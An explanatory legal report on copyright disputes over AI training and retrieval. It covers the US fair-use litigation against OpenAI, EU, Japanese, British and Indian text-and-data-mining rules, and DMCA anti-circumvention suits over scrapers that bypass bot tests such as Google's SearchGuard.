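None of these rulings binds Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan, who dismissed Ziff Davis's robots.txt claim and oversees the combined cases against OpenAI and Microsoft. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) traces the combined cases to two 2023 suits, one by the Authors Guild and one by *The New York Times*. On 4 September 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and five news organisations asked Stein for summary judgment, a decision without a trial when the important facts are undisputed. Stein had not ruled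 by 11 November, and no ruling had appeared by early December.

OpenAI argues that the first stage of training is transformative because its models learn from articles without reproducing them. It cites an expert's search of 20 million chats that found 24 word-for-word outputs, or about one in 830,000. That figure comes from PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), a summary of the filing on a website that follows the litigation for authors. If the figure holds up, it is good evidence that ChatGPT rarely reproduces articles word for word, but it doesn't measure how often people read a close summary instead of visiting the newspaper.

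The publishers say that OpenAI copied whole articles for the purpose those articles already serve, delivering news. PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) recounts that they rely on *Warhol* and argue that the defendants had no justification, because their own experts concede that the models did not need news articles to generalise. Alsup had rejected a similar argument against Anthropic, reasoning that it could need a large collection of books without needing any particular one. The publishers' argument is broader because it covers a whole category of writing. It is also hard to reconcile with any claim that models would know much less without news articles.

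The defendants also argue that publishers who put articles on the open web gave an implied licence to copy them. The publishers reply that copyright is not an "opt out" system, and that in any case they objected through their terms of use, by blocking bots and by suing. Robots.txt and similar signals therefore matter to the copyright claims too.

The damages depend heavily on how the court counts works. The publishers assert 10.8 million works and want damages for each article, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). The statute normally sets a minimum of $750 per work for owners who qualify for fixed damages. If all those works qualified, the minimum would be $8.1 billion.

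On 6 November Stein accepted 56 briefs from outsiders. The United States government sided with the defendants, OpenAI and Microsoft. It told Stein that training generative tools on copyrighted texts should not expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. Stein is free to reject the executive branch's opinion. EFF and two library associations also support the defendants. ProPublica and the writers' organisation PEN America support the publishers.

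In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), Sag, a law professor at Emory University, supports neither party but regards training as highly transformative. He relies on two decades of rulings that excused copying by machines when the copies did not communicate the author's expression to a new audience. The Copyright Alliance replies in its own brief that *Warhol* has weakened those precedents, and that training would not automatically be fair use even if it were transformative.

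The Copyright Alliance cites deals between AI companies and owners of news, music and images as proof that a licensing market exists and that unpaid copying harms it. Sag considers this circular, because owners have no right to control the market for a transformative use. Sag also argues that some of the deals pay for access to content or an end to litigation, and that they do not establish a market for training rights across the whole internet, where licensing everything would be impossible. Part of this dispute depends on what the contracts grant.

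Sag concedes two points that may help the publishers. An AI product might harm a work by indirectly substituting for its expression, and a developer's lack of lawful access to a work might count under the fourth factor. The second point is relevant to the allegations about paywalled articles; those allegations became public in the case in September 2026. Bypassing a paywall can also raise a separate claim under Section 1201.

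### Why retrieval may be riskier than training

In a brief of 29 October 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, agrees with OpenAI about training and with the publishers about retrieval (Rijo, 2026, *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use*). It argues that training the models behind ChatGPT was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not. It adds that scraping a page should not count as a "use" at all, so a court should judge what the company did with the copy rather than the copying itself. But the publishers want OpenAI to be liable from the moment it acquired their articles.

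The Foundation has its own interest in this outcome. Anyone may republish Wikipedia's text if they credit it and keep the result under the same open licence. A company that can rely on fair use needs no licence and can ignore both conditions. If retrieval falls outside fair use, ChatGPT has to credit the Wikipedia passages it reproduces. The Foundation also says that neither side explores how retrieval disturbs the flow of information between authors and their audiences. Rijo considers that claim debatable, and the publishers' October brief challenges retrieval directly.

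The hospital article shows why the distinction between training and retrieval matters legally. In training, the article is one of a vast number of documents used to adjust the model, and the newspaper would struggle to connect any later answer to it. In retrieval, the software copies the article into the model's prompt because someone has asked about that hospital. The model then uses the article to write an answer that serves the same purpose, which is to tell a reader whether the hospital is solvent.

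The fourth factor also applies differently to retrieval. To show harm from training, the newspaper may have to prove dilution, which Alsup would not consider and Chhabria found no evidence of. With retrieval, it can point to a specific article and an answer that left a reader with no further reason to visit, and could use server logs and visitor numbers as evidence. Sag's defence of training is also weaker here, since it covers copies that never carry the author's expression to a new audience, and a retrieved answer may carry that expression to one.

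Stein has to follow two earlier decisions by the Second Circuit. In 2015 the court allowed Google to scan millions of books, make them searchable and show a few lines around each search term. In 2018 it ruled against TVEyes, which recorded television broadcasts so that paying clients could search them and watch clips of up to ten minutes. The clips gave clients too much of what Fox News, the copyright owner, had to sell. An answer that states the hospital's debt and links to the article resembles Google's search results, while one that retells the whole investigation in similar language is closer to TVEyes's clips.

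The strength of the Foundation's position therefore depends on what answer engines produce. Answers based on retrieval can range from a single figure to a page of near-quotation, and a ruling against one kind would not necessarily apply to the others.

### Reading a page to check a claim

Automated fact-checking also works by retrieval, so a broad ruling against retrieval could catch it along with ChatGPT.

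Fact-checkers have a strong defense against copyright claims. If a chatbot's answer puts the hospital's debt at $4 million, a checker may state that the newspaper reported $40 million, because copyright does not protect facts. The checker may usually also quote the sentence that contains the figure. Section 107 lists criticism, comment, news reporting and research among the typical purposes of fair use. A verdict such as "contradicted", with a link and one quoted sentence, does not substitute for a subscription to the newspaper.

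The tool also has to copy the full article to find the sentence it publishes, and courts have ruled both ways on such hidden copies. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, excused a games company that had copied Sega's code to learn how to make compatible games. In 1994, the Second Circuit ruled against the oil company Texaco, whose scientists had photocopied journal articles to keep for reference, partly because publishers already offered licences for photocopying. Nobody outside Texaco saw the copies, just as Ross's customers never saw the headnotes. Under these cases, a commercial checking service that stores thousands of full articles faces more legal risk than one that opens a page, extracts a sentence and deletes the rest.

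The argument over scraping could matter more to fact-checking tools than the argument over answers. If Stein accepts the publishers' theory that liability begins when a work is acquired, a fact-checking tool needs a defence for every page it opens, including those that turn out to be irrelevant. Under the Foundation's theory, the court would judge the tool by its verdicts and quotations, for which it has the strongest defence.

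If OpenAI lost on retrieval, the ruling would probably also affect small tools that rely on search APIs. An API operator worried about damages for each article might shorten its extracts, drop some publishers or charge more to cover licences. OpenAI could pay for licences or redesign its answers, but a non-profit fact-checker might be left with only the headline from a search result. A ruling that retrieval is fair use would remove much of that legal risk, but a newspaper could still refuse to send its page to the checker.

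## How do the rules differ in Europe, Britain and Asia?

Judge Stein compared robots.txt to a sign asking people to keep off the grass. In the European Union, however, copyright owners can opt out of text and data mining, so the same file can determine whether a developer's copy is lawful. Owners in Japan have much less power to refuse. Britain permits text and data mining only for non-commercial research. In India, a government committee has proposed letting developers train on everything as long as they pay.

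### Articles 3 and 4

Both EU exceptions come from *Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2019), which member states had to write into their own law. It defines text and data mining as "any automated analytical technique" for analysing digital text and data to generate information, such as patterns or trends.

Article 3 covers research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as libraries and archives, that mine works for scientific research. They need lawful access to the works, for example through a subscription or because the works are on the open web. Rightsholders cannot opt out, and contract terms that forbid the mining are unenforceable. The researchers may also keep their copies, for instance to verify their results.

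Article 4 covers everyone else, including companies, and allows mining for any purpose. It too requires lawful access, and it lets people keep copies only for as long as the mining takes. The permission does not apply if the rightsholder has expressly reserved the work. For content on the open web, the reservation should be machine-readable, roughly meaning that a program can find it and act on it.

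If the newspaper with the hospital article has validly opted out, a university team may still copy the article to study how local papers report debt, but a chatbot developer needs a licence or another exception. Neither provision requires the newspaper to send either of them the page.

### The LAION litigation

The leading case on opt-outs concerns a photo by Robert Kneschke. According to Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V*, the German non-profit LAION built a public dataset of more than 5.85 billion image-text pairs for training AI. In 2021 it downloaded the photo from a stock agency's website to compare the image with its description. Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)* explains that the agency's terms, written in ordinary language, prohibited "automated programs" from scraping or downloading. Kneschke argued that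 this prohibition was an opt-out.

A Hamburg court dismissed the claim against LAION in September 2024 under the research exception. The judges also suggested that ordinary language might count as machine-readable because language models can now understand it. IPWatchdog's *German Court Says Non-Commercial AI Training Data Meets Scientific Research Exception* (2024) objects that the judges did not address the technology available in 2021, when LAION copied the photo, more than a year before ChatGPT came out.

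On 10 December 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Hamburg dismissed Kneschke's appeal because LAION could rely on the research exception, which applies even when a rightsholder opts out. According to Freshfields, a law firm, the court also found for LAION under the general exception, because the agency's clause was not machine-readable. Under the ruling, heise online's *AI Training* reports, the rightsholder has to show that there was a machine-readable reservation, and the user has to show that it complied. Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025) calls the judgment the first by an EU court to examine machine-readability in any depth in an AI case. Kneschke then appealed to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

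Under the appeal court's reasoning, a newspaper that wrote "no AI training" on its terms page in 2021 but did not block crawlers in robots.txt had not opted out. The ruling also raises a concern about research datasets, because companies can download them. But LAION's dataset consists of links and descriptions, so a company that trains on the pictures has to make its own copies. Those copies need their own legal basis, which for a commercial developer is Article 4, under which rightsholders can opt out.

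### The AI Act and the code of practice

Under copyright law, a publisher has to discover the copying and sue. The EU's AI Act adds a duty that a regulator enforces. Providers of general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including using state-of-the-art technology to find and respect Article 4 opt-outs. The duty also applies to open models that anyone can download. Providers must publish a summary of their training data too.

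These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine providers a year later. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A publisher cannot claim damages under the Act, although it can complain to the Commission and sue separately for infringement.

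In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that gives providers one way to show compliance. Signatories promise to use crawlers that follow robots.txt and to respect other machine-readable opt-outs that rightsholders have widely adopted. They also promise not to bypass paywalls when they crawl for training. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. Meta refused, but it still has to respect valid opt-outs because the Act requires it.

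The code does not settle which other signals count. In *Copyright & AI*, published on a technology industry website, Wham (2026) warns that the Commission could raise costs by mandating ineffective opt-out mechanisms. Wham prefers international standards, but a publisher might reply that the relevant standard was still a draft in August 2026.

Data protection law may give robots.txt more weight. Rijo (2026) reports in *EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt* that the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national privacy regulators, has drafted guidelines advising AI developers to avoid sites that use the file to block scraping. The Board took comments until 30 October 2026. Its advice concerns personal data, so it could apply to a hospital article that names patients or staff, regardless of who owns the copyright.

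### The opinion on Gemini

The EU's highest court is considering its first case on generative AI. On 3 November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an advocate general (an independent adviser to the court), advised the judges on how to decide it. His opinion does not bind them, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). The judges have begun deliberating and will rule later.

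Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google over its chatbot Gemini under Article 15 of the 2019 directive, which gives press publishers a right over online uses of their publications, separate from copyright. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) recounts the publisher's one example. The publisher's website had reported that a singer wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton, and a user asked Gemini for a summary. Gemini described a pool 25 metres long, 15 metres wide and 5 metres deep that would hold 1,000 cubic metres of water. None of this was in the article, and a pool of that size would hold 1,875 cubic metres.

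Szpunar advises that an answer based on retrieval can infringe the publisher's right in either of two situations:

- The chatbot obtained the article unlawfully, for instance by bypassing a paywall or another effective technical barrier.
- The answer reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original.

A chatbot may repeat facts from an article it accessed lawfully, because the right protects the publisher's investment without giving it a monopoly on news. But a paraphrased answer can still infringe. The provider is liable if infringing uses are inherent in its business model or if it has not taken credible and effective measures against them.

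On this test, Gemini may report that the hospital owes $40 million and link to the newspaper, but it may not retell the investigation scene by scene in slightly different words. Szpunar thought the dolphin summary probably did not infringe. Under this right, an answer full of made-up details can therefore be safer for Google than an accurate answer that follows the article closely. A publisher would need to rely on a different law to take action over a chatbot's garbled version of its reporting.

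Google also argued that publishers who leave articles open implicitly consent to their use, as OpenAI argues in New York. Szpunar rejected this, partly because a publisher that blocks Google's shared bots may become less visible in search. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, finds this reasoning hard to reconcile with Szpunar's later statement that publishers have a "strong bargaining position" because chatbots need their news. Schrepel's argument is stronger in Google's case, because a publisher that can refuse Gemini only by risking its search traffic is in a weak position to negotiate. Competition authorities have investigated that dependence on Google search.

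Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) called the opinion a setback, which is a fair description of its treatment of retrieval but not of training. Szpunar considered the training questions hypothetical, since nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, but he still concluded that Article 4 generally permits training. Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, reports that Szpunar accepts robots.txt and Google-Extended as ways to opt out. He would also accept terms of use if current crawlers can reliably understand them. That could now help a newspaper whose terms prohibit training, although it would not necessarily have helped Kneschke in 2021.

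Not everyone agrees that Article 4 covers training. The IPKat's *TDM exceptions (not just the three-step test) don’t allow all unlicensed AI* (2025) argues that the mining exceptions do not cover all AI development. Exceptions must also pass the "three-step test" in international copyright law: they must be limited to special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work, and must not unreasonably harm its owner. Szpunar found that training passes, although he accepted that a market for training licences already exists and that free training would reduce its revenue. In November 2025, a Munich court took a narrower view of the mining exception, holding that OpenAI had infringed copyright in song lyrics its models had memorised and that the exception did not cover those copies.

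In *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues (2026) urged the Court to be cautious about the case. Szpunar (2026) says in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional and that he may refine them in future cases. If the judges agree that those questions are inadmissible, the ruling will not settle how copyright law applies to AI training.

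### Japan, Britain and compulsory payment

Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act, in effect since 2019, lets anyone use a work for data analysis, or for any other purpose that does not involve people enjoying the ideas or feelings it expresses. This exception covers commercial training and has no general opt-out. It does not apply where the use would unreasonably harm the owner's interests, and guidance from Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs gives the example of copying a database that its owner sells for analysis. A newspaper that sells its archive for analysis therefore has a better case than one that only objects to the use of its work.

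Japan's exception fits retrieval less well than training, because an answer may give readers the expression they would have enjoyed in the article. A separate provision allows services that search for information to show minor portions of works. Japan may therefore restrict answers even though its training exception is very broad. In August 2025 three of the country's largest newspapers, the *Yomiuri*, the *Nikkei* and the *Asahi*, sued the answer engine Perplexity in Tokyo.

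British law is stricter about training than EU law. Since 2014 it has let anyone with lawful access copy a work for computational analysis, but only for non-commercial research. A contract cannot take that permission away. In December 2024 the government proposed an exception with an opt-out, much like the EU's. Musicians, writers and publishers campaigned against it, and in March 2026 the government reported that it no longer had a preferred option. A company that wants to train a commercial model in Britain still needs licences for most of the text it copies.

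In December 2025 a committee appointed by India's industry department proposed a compulsory licence that would let AI developers train on any work they had lawfully accessed. Copyright owners could not refuse, but a central body would collect royalties for them from developers' AI revenue. Nasscom, India's technology trade association, dissented and asked for a copyright exception that would let owners opt out.

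| Regime | Who may copy for mining or training | Can the owner refuse? | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 3 | Research and heritage institutions | No | None required |
| EU, Article 4 | Anyone | Yes, by a valid opt-out | Only if the owner opts out and sells a licence |
| Japan | Anyone | Not by objecting alone | None required |
| Britain | Anyone doing non-commercial research | No | Commercial users need licences |
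| India (2025 proposal) | AI developers | No | Compulsory royalties |

An Indian-style licence would stop copyright from removing sources from training, though a publisher could still block the crawler. It would be hard to fit into EU law. Belgian law makes online services negotiate with press publishers under an authority's supervision. Advocate General Szpunar accepted this in principle, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026). But he advised that both sides must be free not to sign a contract and that publishers must stay free to refuse permission or give it without charge, choices they would not have under India's proposal.

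### Where a fact-checker fits

The EU directive gives fact-checkers no special status. To use Article 3, a body must have scientific research, or education that includes research, as its primary goal. It must also be non-profit, reinvest all its profits in research, or have a state-recognised public-interest mission. A company with decisive influence over the body must not get preferential access to its research results.

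A university laboratory that builds a fact-checking system should qualify. A charity that mainly publishes verdicts on politicians' claims probably would not, even if its methods are careful. The LAION ruling might help such a charity, because the court accepted a small association that built a dataset for others to study. A separate research institute that collected claims and evidence and published them freely would have a stronger case than the charity's newsroom. Funding from an AI company would not disqualify the institute unless the company gained control and privileged access.

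Commercial newsrooms come under Article 4 on the same terms as OpenAI, so the wording of an opt-out matters to them. If the newspaper refuses only GPTBot, a rival newsroom may still mine the hospital story. If the newspaper reserves all text and data mining, the rival needs another legal basis, even though it has no intention of training a chatbot.

Most fact-checking does not require mining a whole archive. A tool that opens the hospital article, finds the debt figure and discards the page may be able to use the EU's exception for temporary copies, and quotation rules cover a sentence quoted in the published verdict. Szpunar's approach would also help, because it leaves facts free to use once the tool has lawfully accessed the page. It would not help a tool that bypasses a paywall, even if the verdict is short.

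In Britain and Japan, whether copying is allowed depends on its purpose instead of the type of institution doing it. A British charity could argue that checking claims is non-commercial research, but a newspaper funded by advertising would struggle to make that argument. In Japan, either could analyse an article to test a claim. Japan is therefore the easiest of these places to run an automated checker, as far as copyright is concerned, and the EU is the easiest for a university that wants to mine pages whose owners object.

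### Different models, or training elsewhere?

A country's copyright law generally covers only copying within its borders, so a developer can train in a permissive country and sell the model in a strict one. Getty Images, a photo agency, ran into this problem when it sued Stability AI in London over an image generator. It dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training had happened in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court ruled that the model did not store Getty's photos and so was not itself an infringing copy, which meant Britain's strict rule did not keep the model out of the country.

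The preamble to the EU's AI Act says that any provider selling a model in the EU should respect copyright holders' opt-outs, wherever the training took place. The preamble has less legal force than the Act's articles, and the Commission would have to enforce it against companies whose crawlers and data centres are abroad. If it can, a developer gains little by moving its training to Texas or Tokyo unless it also gives up European customers.

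*The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026) nevertheless warns that strict mining rules will drive companies to more permissive countries. Biga estimates that unrestricted mining could add €1.2 trillion to the EU's economy by 2035, and that the opt-out system would preserve €942 billion of that compared with a system requiring prior permission. Meta funded the research, and the figures come from economic modelling rather than a count of companies that moved. Even a count would not isolate the effect of copyright, because developers also choose locations based on electricity, chips and staff.

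Biga also argues that restrictive countries lose the chance to build models that understand their own culture and language. But large developers usually sell the same model in many countries, and a separate training run for each legal system would be expensive. If Hungarian publishers opted out in large numbers and developers complied, a user in Tokyo would get a model with the same gaps in Hungarian news as a user in Budapest. The large AI companies' shared training opt-out also works across borders, because a site in any country can use it. *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) traces it to a proposal by Anthropic's Kevin Kelley.

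A company can vary a chatbot's answers by country much more easily than the model itself, because it can change what the chatbot retrieves or quotes without retraining. If the Court follows Szpunar, Google could give readers in Budapest a few facts and a link while readers elsewhere get a full summary of the same article.

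## Is it illegal to get past a barrier against bots?

Suppose the newspaper with the hospital article stops relying on robots.txt and installs a bot test that admits readers and blocks programs. A company disguises its crawler as a reader and downloads the article anyway. Under American law, the newspaper can sue over the copy, and the company can reply that the copying was fair use. The newspaper can also sue over the disguise under Section 1201, and it might win that claim even if the copying was fair use. In July 2026, two federal judges ruled eleven days apart on claims of this kind involving the same barrier and the same scraping company. One dismissed the lawsuit, and the other let most of it go ahead.

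### What Section 1201 prohibits

Congress passed Section 1201 in 1998 as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), when it was mainly worried about pirated films and software. The law treats two kinds of barrier differently. An access control limits who can open a work, like the password on a music streaming service. A copy control limits what people can do with the work, for example by stopping them from saving a copy. The table is based on the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 of Title 17* (2026).

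| Barrier | Bypassing it | Supplying tools or services to bypass it |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | Prohibited, 1201(a)(1) | Prohibited, 1201(a)(2) |
| Copy control | Not prohibited, though the copying may infringe copyright | Prohibited, 1201(b) |

Bypassing a copy control does not violate Section 1201, so defendants often argue that the barrier they got past was only a copy control. Some barriers, such as the encryption on DVDs, control both access and copying.

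Under the definitions in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*, a plaintiff with an access control claim must prove that a copyrighted work is behind the barrier. The barrier must require, "with the authority of the copyright owner", some information, process or treatment before anyone can reach the work. The plaintiff must also prove that the defendant avoided, bypassed or disabled the barrier without that authority. A plaintiff who sues a supplier must show that the tool is mainly for circumvention, judged by its design, its marketing or its lack of other commercial uses.

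The statute has permanent exemptions for activities such as security testing, but none for journalism or fact-checking. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can add temporary exemptions, after considering the effect of the ban on news reporting and research, among other things. These can protect someone who bypasses a barrier but not a company that supplies the tools to do it, so a small fact-checking group with an exemption would still have to build its own.

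### Why not just sue for infringement?

Section 1201 leaves fair use intact as a defence to infringement, but getting past an access control is a separate violation. In 2001 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, ruled against a magazine that had posted software for decrypting DVDs, even though some people wanted to make fair use of the films. An AI developer could therefore persuade a court that training is fair use and still owe damages for how it obtained the text.

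Courts disagree about whether the plaintiff must show a link between the circumvention and copyright infringement, which lawyers call an infringement nexus. In 2004 the Federal Circuit, an appeals court that mostly hears patent cases, required one. It ruled for a company that sold a universal garage door remote, because customers did not infringe any copyright by opening their own garages. In 2010 the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, rejected the requirement in a case about Blizzard's attempt to block a program that automatically played its online game *World of Warcraft*. A plaintiff in California can therefore bring an access control claim without showing that the defendant infringed a copyright.

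The law also helps companies that display work they don't own, such as Reddit with its users' posts and Google with most of what appears in its search results. Normally only a copyright owner or exclusive licensee can sue for infringement, but "any person injured" by a violation of Section 1201 can bring a claim.

Damages run from $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. If each page counted as one act, a company that got past the newspaper's bot test on 1,000 pages would owe at least $200,000, no matter how little of the text it used.

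### The same barrier in two courts

SerpApi, a company in Austin, Texas, runs automated searches on Google and sells the results to other businesses. In January 2025 Google launched SearchGuard, which sends a small test to the browser of any visitor it does not recognise. An ordinary browser passes without the user noticing, but programs that run searches in bulk usually fail. Google alleges that SerpApi got past SearchGuard by making its searches look as if a person had made them, and by sharing one machine's pass with others that had not taken the test.

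Reddit sued first, in New York in October 2025. It licenses posts to Google, and it claimed that scrapers it had blocked from its site were taking the posts from Google's results instead. The defendants include SerpApi and Perplexity, an answer engine that allegedly used SerpApi's service to find Reddit text for its answers. Google sued SerpApi in California two months later.

On 20 July 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed all of Google's claims, though she let Google rewrite some of them. On 31 July Judge Paul Engelmayer, who sits in the same Manhattan court as Judge Stein, allowed most of Reddit's claims to proceed. Both judges were ruling on motions to dismiss, in which a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides whether the case can continue. Reddit therefore still has to prove that SerpApi and Perplexity did what it alleges.

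| Question | *Google v. SerpApi*, 20 July | *Reddit v. SerpApi*, 31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Can the plaintiff sue without owning the works? | Yes | Yes |
| Is there a copyrighted work behind SearchGuard? | Not in ordinary results; sometimes in information boxes | Plausibly, in some snippets |
| Did the owners authorise SearchGuard? | Google had not alleged enough | Plausibly |
| Did the defendants circumvent it? | Adequately alleged | Adequately alleged, for both SerpApi and Perplexity |
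| Outcome | Dismissed, with limited permission to amend | Main claims proceed |

Although the judges reached different outcomes, both rejected SerpApi's argument that only copyright owners are within the "zone of interests" the law protects. According to MLex's *US judge allows Reddit anti-circumvention claims vs. Perplexity AI, SerpAPI* (2026), Engelmayer wrote that Reddit "epitomizes" the online marketplace for copyrighted works that Congress wanted to promote. He also found it plausible that SerpApi's service harmed Reddit financially by removing Perplexity's reason to buy a licence from Reddit as other AI companies had done.

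Both judges also considered the alleged disguises circumvention. SerpApi says it only reads pages that are open to the public, but PPC Land (2026) reports that Gonzalez Rogers found the allegations about human-looking searches and shared passes sufficient. She also rejected SerpApi's argument that a company must sell circumvention technology to break the rule against supplying it, because providing it as a service is enough.

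### Are search results copyrighted works?

Google had described its search results as compilations of public information, often accompanied by a Knowledge Panel, an information box that "may contain some copyrighted content". Gonzalez Rogers took this to mean that some results contain copyrighted material and others do not. She permanently dismissed the claims over pages without any, because SearchGuard does not control access to a protected work on those pages. Stan (2026), in *Court tosses Google's DMCA suit against scraper SerpApi*, lists web addresses, snippets and factual index data among the material outside the law's protection.

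In New York, Reddit argued that the snippets themselves contained protected writing, and SerpApi replied that they were too short for copyright. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC*, Engelmayer answered that the rule against protecting short phrases covers things like names and slogans, usually of one to four words. He said an excerpt of several sentences can be creative enough for copyright, and Reddit needed only some of its snippets to qualify.

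Google had good reason not to make Reddit's argument. Its results pages display text from millions of other websites, mostly without a licence, so telling a court that each snippet is a copyrighted work would be awkward. Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026) quotes Meredith Rose, a DMCA specialist at the non-profit Public Knowledge, as saying of Google, "They have talked themselves into a little bit of a corner."

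### Can a barrier control access if anyone can read the page?

SerpApi and Perplexity argued that SearchGuard could not be an access control because it lets every human visitor see the results. Engelmayer disagreed and compared SearchGuard to facial recognition that opens a house to its residents but not to anyone else.

The comparison is imperfect, since SearchGuard admits any stranger who is human. But the statute applies if the barrier requires a process before anyone can reach the work, and even a human reader's browser has to pass SearchGuard's test. Stein's comparison of robots.txt to a sign on the grass does not fit SearchGuard, because robots.txt has no such step.

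Older cases give more support to SerpApi's argument that the same material is available elsewhere. In a 2004 dispute over printer cartridges, the Sixth Circuit reasoned that a lock on the front door does not control access to a house if the back door is open. The Ninth Circuit adopted the comparison in the *World of Warcraft* case. Many Reddit posts are on public pages, and Reddit's own policy describes most of its platform as open to everyone without an account. Reddit answers that it blocks scrapers on those pages, so the back door is locked to bots too. SerpApi's open-door argument did not persuade Gonzalez Rogers in July either, and the company has preserved it for appeal.

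Older case law on bot tests mostly favours plaintiffs. In *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007), a California court treated a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from programs, as an access control. According to an article published by the legal directory Chambers (2026), programs could not solve CAPTCHAs reliably at the time, and courts may rule differently now that AI can. AI's ability to solve them should not by itself defeat a claim, because every Section 1201 case involves a barrier that somebody got past. But a test that almost any program passes would be harder to defend as an effective control.

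### Who gave permission for the lock?

Google had the most trouble with the requirement that a barrier have the copyright owner's authority. It had licences to display photographs in its Knowledge Panels, but it had told the court nothing about their terms. Gonzalez Rogers would not assume that permission to show a photograph included permission to block bots from it.

Reddit gave more detail, describing restrictions in its contract with Google and a duty to protect Reddit's content from unauthorised access. Reddit's user agreement gives the company broad rights over users' posts. Reddit (2026) argued in its brief that copyright owners need not help design, install or run a barrier. Engelmayer agreed that they do not have to approve the specific technology, as long as they have broadly authorised measures to control access.

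A Reddit user may not expect that accepting Reddit's terms authorises Google's bot test. SerpApi argues that those terms let Reddit copy, distribute and display posts, but don't mention restricting access to them. Engelmayer, however, considered users' ability to delete posts when he found that scraping could harm Reddit's reputation. Someone who writes about an addiction and later deletes the post may reasonably expect it to disappear, but a scraper may still have a copy.

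Engelmayer did not decide whether Section 1201 requires a link to infringement, which SerpApi (2026) had argued Reddit's claims lacked. He held that Reddit's claims would meet such a requirement anyway, leaving the question open for later cases in New York. He dismissed the Section 1201(b) claim because SearchGuard controls who gets the page but not what they do with it. He also dismissed Reddit's unfair competition and unjust enrichment claims because federal copyright law displaces them, but let a conspiracy claim proceed.

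### Google's second attempt

Google filed a narrower complaint on 10 August. It dropped its claims about Google Shopping and Google Maps, and identified four sources of permission for SearchGuard: its Reddit licence, contracts with two unnamed companies, and its own privacy policy. PPC Land's *SerpApi asks judge to end Google's scraping case over three unseen contracts* (2026) notes that the only specific works mentioned in the complaint were photographs of the baseball players Babe Ruth in 1921 and Willie Mays in 1951. SerpApi replied that neither photograph was still under copyright.

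On 9 November Gonzalez Rogers dismissed this complaint too. According to Novaknown, she rejected all four sources and called the allegations about one of the unnamed partners "bare and conclusory". Schwartz (2026) stresses in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* that the judge did not rule SerpApi's scraping lawful. She gave Google until 30 November to amend again. Missing that deadline would end the case for good.

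After the July rulings, differences between the companies' complaints could explain why the two judges reached different results. That explanation is weaker after November, because Google also relied on its Reddit licence and still lost. SerpApi had objected that Google was quoting Reddit's description of the contract rather than the contract itself, and that neither company had shown the contract to a court. If the New York case continues, Reddit will probably have to produce it. A clause that clearly requires Google to keep bots away from Reddit's posts would help both plaintiffs, while a vague promise of security would help SerpApi.

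Google's difficulty in proving permission may be temporary, because companies can address the problem in future contracts. Businesses should be in a stronger position if their contracts clearly document who may deploy protective technology, according to *Reddit DMCA anticircumvention decision strengthens the value of structured data licensing*, a post on the lawyer's blog internetcases. The ruling on ordinary search results would be harder for Google to overcome, because a contract cannot make a list of links a copyrighted work.

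### The YouTube lawsuits

Video creators and record companies have brought similar claims over YouTube. By May 2026, according to Chambers, plaintiffs had filed more than twenty suits alleging that defendants violated Section 1201 by using automated tools to download YouTube videos and other web data. Nvidia and Apple are among the companies facing these claims. Many cases were still at an early stage in May, and no court had decided at trial that downloading YouTube videos for AI training violates Section 1201.

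The recent complaints focus on YouTube's "rolling cipher", a changing code that software must work out before it can get the video file. In January 2026, a federal court in California found allegations about the cipher sufficient for a claim to proceed in *Cordova v. Huneault*, a dispute between two YouTubers. In April, a New York court did the same in Sony Music's case against Uncharted Labs, the company behind the AI music generator Udio. Both courts put off deciding whether the cipher really is an access control.

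*Cordova* may matter to people who criticise or check videos, though it does not involve AI training. The defendant allegedly downloaded another creator's videos to make reaction videos, which show clips with commentary. If the cipher proves to be an access control, a critic could make fair use of a clip and still break the law by downloading it.

The main dispute in these cases is whether the cipher controls access or copying. Anybody can watch a public YouTube video, so defendants say the cipher only stops people from saving it. If the cipher controls only copying, bypassing it does not violate Section 1201, although the download may infringe copyright. In *Hattler v. Ashton* (2017), a California court read the ban on bypassing access controls to exclude technology that lets people see a work but restricts copying. Plaintiffs reply that one measure can control both access and copying.

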